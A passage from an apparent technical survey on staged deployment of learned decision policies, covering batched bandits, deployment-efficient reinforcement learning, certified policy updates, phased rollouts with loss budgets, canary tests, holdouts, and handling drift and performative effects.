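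Even a small increase in the number of deployments can greatly reduce the size of each one. For deterministic policies, Huang and colleagues' method uses *c* × *dH* + 1 deployments, where *c* is an adjustable multiple. Each deployment needs on the order of *H*⁹*d*⁶/ε⁴ trajectories when *c* = 2, and *H*⁵*d*^3.6/ε^2.4 when *c* = 6. Nobody has shown whether this trade-off is the best possible.

### Very few batches for single decisions

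When each case involves only one decision, there are no later steps to discover, so very few stages can be enough. Research on *batched bandits* covers how few batches are needed to keep regret low.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analyse a simple procedure. In the first batch, the system tries all actions equally often. After each batch it drops the actions that have done clearly worse than the best one, and tries the remaining ones equally often in the next. In the last batch it uses only the action with the best average. For a million cases and a small number of actions, their bound on the regret falls very quickly with the number of batches, ignoring constants and logarithms:

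| Batches | Order of the regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| No limit | 1,000 |

Four or five batches are therefore almost as good as changing the policy after every case. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of cases, so it hardly grows. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) proved this for two actions, and Gao and colleagues extended it to any number. They also consider the stricter goal of very low regret whenever one action is clearly better than the rest. That takes about log *T* batches for *T* cases, or roughly 14 for a million.

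The batches have to be very unequal. With four batches and a million cases, the policy changes after about 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 cases. The first batch is short because there is no data yet to rule out bad actions, so many cases are wasted on them. Each later batch can be longer than the one before because only actions close to the best are left. Gao and colleagues prove that letting the data determine when each batch ends barely improves the worst case. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for problems in which similar actions have similar rewards.

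Stages of unequal size conflict with the definition of deployment complexity. Qiao and Wang point out that achieving the best possible regret with stages of similar size takes about √*T* of them, which is 1,000 for a million cases. The first stage runs before the system has learned anything, so a long one causes too much loss. A few equal stages may be fine if the operator cares only about the final policy, but if losses along the way matter too, the first stages should be much shorter than the later ones.

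The results for single decisions mostly hold when the best action depends on the situation. According to *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024), a nearly constant number of policy updates can match the regret of a system that updates after every case, provided rewards change smoothly between similar situations. However, *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) shows that the best batch sizes depend on how often the two best actions are nearly tied, which an operator usually doesn't know in advance. With a fixed number of batches, worst-case regret therefore grows faster than it would if the operator knew how often these near-ties occur.

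A few batches are enough only if the system also keeps its log. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) considers a system that carries only a small summary from one batch to the next. To do nearly as well as possible, the system has to learn whether each action is good, which is roughly one bit per action. If its memory holds *W* bits, *B* batches can pass on at most *BW* bits, so the number of batches must be at least on the order of the number of actions divided by *W*. With 1,000 actions and a memory of 20 bits, that is about 50 batches instead of four or five. Storing every case with its propensity avoids this problem.

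### When several batches are unavoidable

When each case is one decision, a million cases need only about four batches, whereas the lock needs at least seven large stages. In *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023) proved that no fixed number of deployments is enough for every problem with sufficiently informative data.

The lower bound applies to processes that continue indefinitely, with rewards discounted over time, where the long-run value of each action is assumed to be a weighted sum of *d* features. In each batch, the learner may query any situations and actions. For each query it receives the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next, so the feedback has no sampling noise. Even so, if the total number of queries is polynomial in *d*, the number of batches must grow at least as fast as log log *d*.

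The difficulty arises because the value of an action depends partly on the value of the situation that follows it, so each query gives one equation with two unknown values. In an unfavourable process, the two values nearly cancel in certain directions of feature space, and the equation contains no information about those hidden directions. Discounting prevents the cancellation for queries that point almost exactly along a hidden direction. But the hidden directions are unknown, and a polynomial number of queries can check only a few of the possible directions.

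After the first batch, a space of about *d*^(1/4) dimensions can remain completely unknown. The learner can then identify that space and target it with the next batch, but that batch can still leave about *d*^(1/16) dimensions unknown, and so on. If *d* is a million, about 32 dimensions remain after one batch and two after the next. This proof therefore shows a need for only a few extra batches. Johnson and colleagues don't know whether log log *d* is the true minimum, and they note that a better result in geometry could raise their bound to log *d*.

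One version of the result concerns evaluating a policy, which is what a certificate requires. The learner finds out which policy to evaluate only after collecting all the data, much as an operator logs a stage before knowing the next candidate. A fixed number of batches may then be too few to determine how good the policy is, even with perfect feedback. The result doesn't hold when the number of actions is finite, so it doesn't affect the shop, which chooses among articles, refunds and calls. It matters more for systems with continuous controls, such as the force a robot applies.

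### Experiments with few deployments

The first experiments on deployment efficiency, from 2020, gave a more optimistic impression than the later theory. Matsushima and colleagues tested the algorithm BREMEN on four simulated robots. After each deployment, BREMEN trains several models to predict how the robot will move. It then trains a new policy to imitate the one that collected the latest data, and improves the new policy in small steps using movements simulated by the models. Starting close to the old policy stops the new one from exploiting errors in the models.

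Matsushima and colleagues allowed BREMEN five to ten deployments, each with 100,000 or 200,000 recorded movements, and it learned to control all four robots. It matched or beat the usual results of ME-TRPO, an earlier method based on similar models that normally uses 100 to 300 deployments. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that changes its policy after every movement, needed substantially less data than BREMEN but 100,000 or more deployments. With the same few deployments as BREMEN, the older methods often made hardly any progress.

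BREMEN's results don't contradict the lower bounds. A robot earns some reward for a single good step, so the data show how to improve the policy, whereas the lock gives no reward until the end. The runs also started from a random policy, and nothing prevented a deployed policy from being worse than the one before.

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the number of deployments. Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, kept the total amount of data fixed and divided it equally among 1, 5, 10 or 100 deployments. They used two collections of labelled images: MNIST, which has ten labels, and CIFAR100, which has 100. The system sees an image and chooses a label. The right label earns a reward of 1 with probability 80%, and a wrong one with probability 20%, so no policy can average more than 0.8. The first policy chooses labels at random.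 The table gives the average reward of the final policy for two versions of their method:

| Deployments | MNIST, basic | MNIST, adjusted | CIFAR100, basic | CIFAR100, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.766 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

On CIFAR100, random guessing earns an average reward of 0.206. The system learned almost nothing from a single deployment, because only one logged choice in 100 was the right label. Collecting the same amount of data over 100 deployments raised the reward to 0.558, since each new policy chose the right label more often and so logged more useful examples. On MNIST, the random policy was right one time in ten, which was enough for the system to learn a lot from one deployment. The gains stopped at about ten deployments, when the reward was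 already close to the maximum. An operator can expect extra deployments to help most when the first policy rarely takes the best action.

### How the faster method works

Both versions replace the ordinary importance weight with a smoothed one that grows much more slowly when the propensity is small. For the shop's 20% refund candidate and first log of 1,000 cases, the recommended amount of smoothing counts a successful refund as 6 instead of 10, and a successful help article as 0.80 instead of 0.82. Smoothing therefore always biases the estimate downward, most strongly where the log has the least data. After each stage, the method uses all the data so far to find the policy with the highest smoothed estimate after subtracting a penalty for distance from the first policy. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate.

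The basic version's error bound contains a noise term that doesn't vanish even if the logging policy is already perfect. The adjusted version instead estimates how much better the new policy is than the average of the earlier ones. As the deployed policies approach the best one, that difference shrinks, and so does the noise.

For the basic version, the gap between the final policy and the best possible one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(*mk*), where *k* is the number of deployments and *m* the number of cases in each, so the bound depends only on the total amount of data. For the adjusted version, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/(√*m* × *k*^*a*), where the operator can choose any *a* below 1. If *a* is more than one half, dividing the same data among more deployments improves the guarantee. With *a* = 0.9, for example, using 100 deployments instead of one makes the bound about six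 times smaller for the same total data. However, the bound's constant factor grows without limit as *a* approaches 1, so the guarantee may become useful only after many deployments.

The faster rate depends on two conditions. First, every deployed policy must give the best action at least some minimum probability in every situation. This is weaker than the condition in earlier theory, which required a minimum probability for every action. But an operator who doesn't know which action is best may have to give every action that minimum anyway. Second, the best action must be clearly better than the second best in at least a fixed share of situations. The constant grows as either the minimum probability or the difference between the two actions shrinks. The proof also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same throughout the rollout.

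Haddouche and Sakhi compared their method with sequential counterfactual risk minimization (SCRM), which Zenati and colleagues proposed in 2023. SCRM doubles the size of each stage and trains only on the latest one. With ten stages, the first has about a thousandth of the data and the last has half. In tests on four image collections, SCRM was very cautious in the early stages and stayed behind the adjusted method on all four, although it came closer to the basic version on CIFAR100. The methods differ in stage sizes, in their use of old data and in how they estimate performance, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the results. Still, discarding nine stages of logs seems hard to justify when importance weighting can reuse them.

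### What a safety test at each stage would change

Almost none of these algorithms checks a policy before deploying it. The bandit procedure begins by trying every action equally often, and layer-by-layer exploration sends trajectories where the log has little data. Haddouche and Sakhi started from random guessing, so they had no good baseline to protect. Their performance bound holds for every policy and every stage at once, and could in principle serve as a certificate. But the algorithm deploys the policy with the best score without comparing this bound to any threshold.

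The results therefore show how fast learning can be, but certified learning may be much slower. If no candidate passes its test, the old policy runs again and the stage may add little coverage. Progress was modest in the certified experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Kiyohara and colleagues described earlier, although these are not directly comparable.

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues sketch a version of the problem called "Safe DE-RL", short for safe deployment-efficient reinforcement learning. It adds the requirement that each deployed policy perform at most ε worse than the one before. They propose to meet it in three steps at every stage:

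1. Use all the data so far to compute a cautious policy, with a method that guarantees an improvement or at least no large loss.
2. Compute a second policy whose purpose is to explore.
3. For each trajectory, run the exploring policy with probability α and the cautious one otherwise.

If returns lie between 0 and 1, exploration can lower average performance by at most α, as with the shop's share drawn once per trajectory.

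Small losses add up under this requirement, as they did when the shop compared each candidate only with the policy it would replace. Exploring 100 decisions layer by layer takes 100 deployments, so tolerating a loss of 0.01 at each would permit a total loss of 1, the entire range of returns. As before, comparing every cautious policy with the original baseline avoids this problem.

The number of deployments stays the same under this scheme, but each one takes longer. To collect as many exploratory trajectories as before, each stage has to be 1/α times as large. Suppose a service handles a million trajectories a day and needs a million exploratory ones per stage. Without a safety limit, 12 stages would take 12 days. With α at 1%, each stage would take 100 days, and all 12 would take more than three years.

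Many services don't have enough users for such stages. Huang and colleagues suggest a version of the problem that caps the number of trajectories per stage, for example at the number of patients a hospital treats. To stay under the cap, the operator could split a large stage into smaller ones that run the same policy, but would miss the chance to update the policy between them. The number of deployments needed under such a cap is an open question.

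## Limiting exposure and loss during a stage

A certificate can be wrong, especially if customers have changed since the operator collected the log. Operators therefore usually try a newly certified policy on a small random group, and enlarge the group as results come in. Each level of exposure is a fixed mixture of the old and new policies, so it counts as a separate stage. The operator must choose the size of the first group and decide what evidence justifies enlarging it.

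### A budget for losses

The phased-release algorithm of Li and colleagues derives both from two numbers fixed in advance. The loss budget *B* is the largest total loss the operator will accept over the whole release, and the ruin probability δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The loss is the difference between what the treated users would have produced under the old version and what they produced under the new one. Nobody can observe the first part, so the algorithm estimates it from a control group that keeps the old version. It works as follows:

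1. Divide δ among the stages. With *T* equal shares, each stage may use 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*T*).
2. Combine prior beliefs with the outcomes so far into a posterior, a probability distribution for the average outcome under each version.
3. Use the posterior to predict the total loss, including past losses, if *m* more users get the new version.
4. Solve a quadratic equation for the largest *m* that keeps the chance of exceeding *B* within the stage's share.
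5. Treat that many users, but never more than half of those available, then return to step 2. If no group is small enough, treat nobody.

As with repeated certificate tests, the operator can use decreasing shares if the number of stages is unknown.

### A first and a second stage

Take a loss budget of 100 units, δ = 0.05 and five stages. Each stage may then use about 0.0102, which corresponds to 2.319 standard deviations on a bell curve. Let individual outcomes have a variance of 1 under either version. Before the release, the operator's beliefs about the two averages are independent, centred on zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The predicted loss from *m* treated users then has mean zero and variance

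0.02*m*² + 2*m*.

The first term reflects uncertainty about the two averages, which affects all treated users alike. The second reflects random variation between users, which partly cancels out. For 2.319 standard deviations to fit within the budget, the variance can be at most (100/2.319)², or about 1,860, which limits the group to 259 users.

The number of users allowed depends heavily on the prior. A standard deviation of 0.01 would allow 856, 1 would allow about 30, and 10 would allow only three. The log behind the certificate is a reasonable source for the prior, but not at face value, because the ramp is there partly in case the log was misleading. The shop's estimate for its 20% refund policy had a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, so a prior standard deviation of 10 points would leave some room for error in the log. An operator who distrusts every prior can use the range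 of outcomes instead. If each case is worth between 0 and 1, treating 100 customers once can't lose more than 100 units.

Now suppose 10,000 users arrive in each stage, and the 9,741 in the first control group average exactly zero. The size of the second group depends on how the 259 treated users did:

| Treated users' average in stage one | Largest group in stage two | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
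| +0.1 | 1,577 | 16% |
| 0 | 468 | 5% |
| −0.1 | 172 | 2% |
| −0.2 | 36 | 0.4% |
| Below about −0.24 | 0 | 0% |

A good result raises the forecast and adds to the budget, much as surplus reward allows more exploration in conservative bandits. A bad result lowers both, and the release stops once the observed loss reaches about 62 units. The algorithm keeps the other 38 units in reserve because how the treated users would have done under the old version can only be estimated.

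Chance strongly affects the results at this size. A new version with no effect would average +0.1 or better about one time in 20, and −0.1 or worse just as often.

### How well the budget holds

The published version of *Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov) reports 5,000 simulated releases for each of five settings, with ten stages of 500 users and an allowed ruin probability of 5%. In four settings, including two in which outcomes didn't follow a bell curve, the release exceeded its budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs. In the fifth, the new version got worse at every stage, and the rate was 18.3%. The algorithm forecasts the next stage from the average of earlier ones, so in this setting it always underestimated the loss.

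Li and colleagues also simulated a version that starts out harmful and improves at each stage, as it might if engineers were fixing bugs. With a small budget and a low ruin probability, some releases never reached half the users. Holding back part of the budget during the first five stages let the release expand faster afterward.

The only evidence from real releases comes from one six-stage release at LinkedIn. Li and colleagues had only group averages and variances, so they simulated the individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen roughly the schedule that the algorithm produces with a budget of 1,500, a ruin probability of 1% and most of the budget held back at first. This suggests that the algorithm can produce schedules practitioners would accept. The release provides little evidence about protection from harm, because the new version's average was never below the old one's.

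### LinkedIn's SQR and Apple's fixed schedule

LinkedIn already had a quantitative method. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), short for speed, quality and risk, reports that the company ran over 5,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment went through four levels of exposure, with about six days at each, and in 2015 employees used more than 300 different sequences of levels.

SQR defines the risk of moving to a given level as the relative change in a metric, multiplied by the share of users the feature affects and by the share who would get it at that level. If a feature changes a metric by 4% and affects half of all users, moving to 10% exposure has a risk of 0.2%, and moving to 25% has a risk of 0.5%. With a tolerance of 0.25%, the rollout could move to 10% but not to 25%. The two shares have minimum values in the formula, so serious harm to a small group still counts. Increases and decreases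 both count as risk, because a rise in a metric sometimes turns out to be bad.

Each day, SQR uses a sequential test to compare the risk with the tolerance and picks the highest acceptable exposure level among 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%. To favour speed, the settings allow up to a 20% chance of accepting a level that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of rejecting an acceptable one. If the test is undecided after seven days, SQR recommends moving up.

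The release then stays at 50% for at least a week, to cover a full weekly cycle. Equal groups give the most precise comparison because the variance is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the treated share. At 5% exposure, the same precision requires more than five times as many users.

Xu and colleagues argue that a short stage at higher exposure can cause less loss than a long stage at low exposure. If a change is harmful, two weeks at 10% exposure cause as much loss as 1.4 days at full exposure, and may still provide too little data to detect a 1% fall in revenue. Two days at 50% cause only as much loss as one day at full exposure, and can provide enough data to detect that fall.

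Xu and colleagues replayed the method on 484 past experiments. It recommended taking 71% of them to 50% exposure, in a median of 12 days, or about half the actual time. For 58% of the experiments, it recommended moving up from 5% exposure after one day, and a full week of data never reversed that recommendation. They couldn't measure how much harm the method would have prevented.

SQR limits the harm per day at each level, so a slightly harmful feature can stay within the daily tolerance and still cause a large total loss. Li and colleagues' shared budget prevents this.

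A fixed schedule is simpler. Apple releases an app update to 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and finally 100% of users with automatic updates, over seven days. The developer can pause the release any number of times, for up to 30 days in total, but otherwise exposure grows regardless of the results. Suppose the app has 10,000 users with automatic updates and the update loses 0.1 units per user per day. The total loss is 80 units after three days and 180 after four, so a developer with a loss budget of 100 units has to notice the problem by the fourth day.

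Spotify's *What is a Phased Rollout?* describes an intermediate approach, with named stages, minimum holding times and a team decision before each increase. It argues that a continuous ramp can increase exposure without anyone deciding to proceed.

### Why "no significant harm" is a poor reason to expand

Under SQR's seven-day default, a lack of evidence counts as permission to proceed. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises a similar rule, used by most experimentation platforms, that lets a change meant to have no effect launch if the confidence interval for its effect contains zero. Collecting less data widens the interval and makes the test easier to pass.

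They propose a limit on the expected loss instead, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its average size if it occurs. For an estimated effect *m* with standard error *s*, it equals

*s* × φ(*m*/*s*) − *m* × Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left. Suppose one experiment estimates an effect of zero with a standard error of 3%. It passes the interval rule, but its expected loss is 1.2%. Another estimates a loss of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1%. It fails the interval rule, although its expected loss is only 0.5%. With a limit of 1%, the new rule blocks the first experiment and allows the second.

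Alcain and colleagues at Meta found that a 1% limit on expected loss reproduced all 17 decisions of an expert committee. But they picked the limit to fit those decisions, and only three of the 17 were refusals. When they left out one decision at a time, the rule matched all 14 launches and two of the three refusals. Because expected loss is an average, limiting it also doesn't limit the chance of a large loss, as a limit on ruin probability would.

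Checking more groups of users can make a harmful upgrade more likely to be released. In simulations for *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026), a rule that released an upgrade unless it detected harm in some group accepted a harmful upgrade more than 90% of the time, and more often as the number of groups grew. A likely reason is that controlling false alarms across many groups requires stronger evidence of harm in each.

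### Monitoring and automatic rollback

An operator also needs to catch harm between planned decisions. Engineers call a small trial release a *canary test*. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes statistical tests, used at Netflix on these releases, that stay valid however often engineers check the results. The tests compare whole distributions because a new version can make the longest delays before a film starts worse without changing the average delay.

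In one case, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped films from playing on some devices. Netflix's earlier method, which allowed only one look at the data, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

That speed depends on heavy traffic and immediate outcomes. With a 1% error rate, the method needs about 14,500 observations per group to determine the difference between the two distributions to within 5 percentage points everywhere. It can detect large differences sooner, but the online shop couldn't expect an answer in seconds, because its log has only 1,000 cases and its outcomes take a week.

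*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change as it spreads through the company's servers. Each check specifies a metric, a limit and the phases in which it applies. For many problems, comparing updated servers with unchanged ones works better than a fixed limit, because daily and weekly cycles affect both groups. If a check fails, most systems restore the previous version automatically, while some pause and call an engineer.

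False alarms were the main ongoing problem, because engineers soon ignore a check that often fires for no reason. Over a year, Meta cut the false alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting teams replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data. An operator can use the same kind of replay to set rollback limits before a release.

Rollback is quick only if the operator has prepared for it. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes gradual changes to production models' inputs that operators can reverse without retraining. For AI agents, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggering a rollback when the agent's pattern of tool use becomes abnormal. Restoring the old policy stops further harm but doesn't undo completed actions, such as refunds already paid.

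Good overall results can also hide losses for some users. In an experiment in *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026), a new model was significantly more accurate overall, but the data did not rule out a drop of up to 4% in its accuracy for women. The operator should therefore choose in advance which groups to monitor separately.

Cautious release can worsen results, as Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, which used 13 streams of real and partly artificial data. Their system put every retrained model through a two-stage canary test and restored the old model if the new one failed. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary test, and with it the option of rollback, improved the net result on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining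 penalties, the full system beat all three simpler policies it was compared with on four streams. The experiments counted all errors equally, so they don't show how useful a canary test is when a few errors could be very serious.

### What each stage must record

A ramp can produce a clear answer about the new version and still leave a poor log for the next certificate. The log needs the following for every case:

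| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact policy version and settings | Computing what that policy would have done, and restoring it |
| Randomly assigned group and the probability of that assignment | Comparing the groups fairly |
| Version the user actually received | Detecting users who switched |
| Situation, action and propensity | Reweighting the case for a new candidate |
| Times of the decision and the outcome | Handling outcomes that arrive late |

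If the shop gives 5% of customers the 20% refund policy and the rest the 2% policy, the overall propensity of a refund is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.9%. When exposure rises to 50%, the propensity rises to 11%. The shop therefore has to store the assignment probability that applied at the time of each decision.

Ignoring the change in exposure can also distort a simple comparison. Suppose both policies succeed in 60% of cases on weekdays and 50% at weekends. The shop gives the new policy to 100 of 1,000 customers on weekdays, then to 500 of 1,000 at the weekend. In the combined log, the new policy succeeds in 51.7% of cases and the old one in 56.4%, although they are equally good. Comparing them within each stage removes the error. Such swings occurred in the LinkedIn release, where the control group's average fell from 0.375 to 0.232 between the third and fourth stages and then rose to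 0.401, while the two versions never differed by more than about 0.001.

Users may not stay in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Anyone can download an Apple update manually during a phased release, and those who do may be unusually keen. The developer should compare users by assigned group, or at least identify those who chose the update themselves.

Late outcomes can make a new policy look better than it is. The shop learns of a failure as soon as the customer writes again, but it can't confirm a success for a week. If it counts every silent customer as a success, recent cases look too good, and a growing treatment group has proportionally more of them than the control group. The shop should count a case only once it is at least a week old, even if it failed sooner. Sadeghian and colleagues apply the same rule by computing accuracy only up to the latest point for which all outcomes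 should have arrived. Checks for corrupted inputs don't need outcomes, so they run on current data. When applying a loss budget, the shop has to count customers whose outcomes are still unknown as part of the next group, because they can still add to the loss.

A policy's effect can also depend on how many people have it. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) recommends comparing the estimated effect at different exposure levels, including an even split. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) combines data from successive levels to estimate the effect of a full release when users influence one another. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses changes in overall performance during the ramp to judge whether an A/B test correctly identifies the better of two learning algorithms that train on each other's data. All three methods require recording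 the exposure level.

### Keeping some users on the old policy

Once everyone has the new policy, the operator can no longer tell whether a fall in performance comes from the policy or from a change in the world. KL and colleagues note that checks against a control group then become meaningless. The usual remedy is to keep a random group, called a *holdout*, on the old policy.

Xu and colleagues recommend long holdouts only for a clear purpose, such as finding out whether an effect lasts after users get used to a feature. In their example, 5% of users stay on the old version, usually for more than a month. They saw many holdouts end with nothing learned.

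The case for a permanent holdout is stronger in a certified rollout, because each new candidate has to beat the baseline policy. Without a holdout, the operator must rely on old baseline data, which may no longer apply. A holdout also preserves coverage. If the shop moves everyone to always refunding, it will log no new cases of sending help articles, so it can't use new data to certify a return to them. Keeping 5% of customers on the original policy, which refunds 2% of the time and sends articles otherwise, gives articles a propensity of 4.9%, so no article in the log would have a weight above about 20.

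If the new policy succeeds 2 percentage points more often, a 5% holdout lowers the overall success rate by 0.1 points. A 1% holdout would lower it by only 0.02 points but need almost five times as many cases for the same precision. When the old policy has a dangerous fault, no one should stay on it, so the holdout has to use the most recent policy without that fault. The shop could also rotate customers through the holdout so that the same people don't always get the worse service, but it would then learn less about long-term effects.

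## Ways the loop fails and how to notice

A certificate is reliable only if the next stage resembles the logged ones and the log accurately records what the system did and how well it worked. If one of these assumptions fails, the formulas still produce a bound that looks like a valid one.

The easiest check is to compare each stage's results with the estimate that justified it. A policy should rarely perform below its 95% lower bound, so a clear shortfall suggests that an assumption has failed. A holdout shows whether conditions have changed for everyone. If only the new policy falls short, the log may be wrong, or people may be responding to the new policy.

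### Drift between stages

All the tests described so far assume *stationarity*, meaning that the mix of situations and the range of results an action produces in each situation stay the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate where this assumption fails. They mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

Even a little drift can invalidate a certificate. The shop's 20% refund policy passed with a lower bound just under 56%, against a threshold of 55%. If the success rates of articles and refunds may each have moved by up to 2 percentage points since then, the bound falls to just under 54% and the policy fails. The shop has to assume some limit of this kind. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) combines old and new data. It requires a known limit on how far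 each action's average has moved, and describes that requirement as information-theoretically necessary.

An operator can also try to forecast the drift. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, present an algorithm called SPIN that works as follows:

1. Use importance weighting to estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode.
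2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the date of deployment.
3. Do the same for the existing safe policy.
4. Compute confidence bounds for both forecasts from the scatter around the curves.
5. Deploy the candidate only if its lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound.

They compared SPIN with an ordinary safety test on a simulated recommender whose users' interests changed with the seasons. Both methods aimed to deploy a policy worse than the safe one at most 5% of the time:

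| Speed of drift | Violations, ordinary test | Violations, SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 11.9% | 6.6% |

Slow drift did the most damage to the ordinary test because it leaves the intervals narrow while the estimates go out of date. Fast drift makes the logged results so variable that the test approves few candidates. Without drift, SPIN improved on the safe policy by less than the ordinary test did (0.62 compared with 0.85). SPIN also assumes that performance changes for reasons unrelated to the policy, and that it changes smoothly, which would be false if a competitor suddenly cut prices.

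Some changes recur, which makes them easier to handle. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) estimates a policy's value on a future date mainly from past records that share a feature with that date, such as the weekday or the season. A shop preparing for December would reweight last December's cases. A model fitted to the whole log adjusts for whatever else has changed, and the estimate is biased to the extent that this adjustment is wrong. Finer features reduce the bias but leave fewer records to reweight, and matching on the weekday alone leaves only about a seventh of the log.

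Simply dropping old data works less well than it might seem. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, tested "sliding windows", which pool only the most recent periods. On film ratings divided into 60-day periods, adding just one earlier period to the current one was enough to make the confidence intervals invalid. Their alternative uses old logs only to build a model that predicts outcomes. A small fresh sample then measures the model's errors, and the estimate is

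average prediction + average of weight × (outcome − prediction).

If the old logs make the model's predictions wrong, the second term corrects the error on average, and the only drawback is a wider interval. A refined version, which also rescales the old predictions to fit the new data, gave intervals that were both valid and the narrowest. However, the estimate describes the period when the operator collected the fresh sample, so a later change can still invalidate the certificate.

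Operators can also watch for drift during a stage. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) repeatedly splits a window of recent data in two, using one part to find a benchmark decision and the other to test whether the deployed decision is worse by more than a set tolerance. A longer window can detect smaller losses but takes longer to fill with new data after a sudden change. For systems that read or write text, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses bets like those described earlier and keeps updating its estimate of what kind of change to look for. An alarm from the second method shows that the customers' messages have changed, but the policy may still work well on them.

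### Reaction to the policy

Sometimes the policy itself causes the change. If the shop refunds more often, some customers may start complaining just to get refunds, and the earlier logs won't contain those complaints.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's return from both. If each day of running lowers both returns by 1%, then after 23 days running earns 7.9, less than walking would have earned if the robot had always walked. A daily comparison still favours running, because on any given day it earns 25% more than walking. A holdout has the same weakness when the damage spreads to it. If customers hear that complaining is rewarded, the mix of complaints changes in both groups, and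 the reaction looks like drift. Chandak and colleagues propose estimating how each policy's performance changes when that policy itself is running, which requires assuming that the way the environment changes stays fixed.

Research on performative prediction studies what happens when an operator keeps retraining a model on data that shift in response to the previous model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proved that retraining converges if this response is weak enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly changes in the data or the model affect the slope of the loss. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a looser condition is enough when the response is only partial.

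Retraining may settle on a policy that isn't good. The policy is only *stable*, meaning that no other policy looks better in the conditions it creates. Always running is stable for the robot, although walking is better in the long run. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) adds that conditions on the strength of the reaction are hard to verify. Randomly mixing policies removes the need for these conditions, but guarantees only a weaker kind of stability, which gives little weight to improvements in states that the deployed policies rarely reach.

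### Limiting each update by the strength of the reaction

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps a safety guarantee while the surroundings react. In its main example, a car driving near a pedestrian has a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path and keeps a margin *r* around it. A smaller margin allows a more direct route, but the new route may make the pedestrian walk differently.

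The first margin must be wide enough to be safe without any data. Each round then has four steps:

1. Drive the current plan many times and record how far the pedestrian strays from the predicted path in each run.
2. Find the distance *q* that covers at least 90% of runs. To allow for sampling error, the method uses a higher percentile of the recorded distances, about the 94th for 1,000 runs.
3. Choose a new margin that covers *q* plus the largest extra movement that the change of plan could cause.
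4. Compute the best plan for the new margin, and deploy it.

The third step depends on the *gain* κ, which is the product of two sensitivities. One is how much the car's controls change when the margin changes, and the other is how far the pedestrian's path can move when the controls change. A gain of 0.25 means that changing the margin by 1 metre can shift the pedestrian by at most 25 centimetres. The new margin must therefore satisfy

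new *r* ≥ *q* + κ × |new *r* − old *r*|.

If *q* is below the old margin, the smallest solution is (*q* + κ × old *r*)/(1 + κ). If *q* is above it, the solution is (*q* − κ × old *r*)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1. Otherwise, widening the margin could provoke at least as much extra movement as it covers. The table shows one example of each case, along with the proven limit on how a round changes the distance from the final margin, ignoring sampling error:

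| Gain κ | New margin (old 2 m, *q* = 0.8 m) | New margin (old 1 m, *q* = 1.2 m) | Distance from final margin multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 m | 1.22 m | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 1.04 m | 1.27 m | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 m | 1.50 m | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 m | 3.00 m | 18 |

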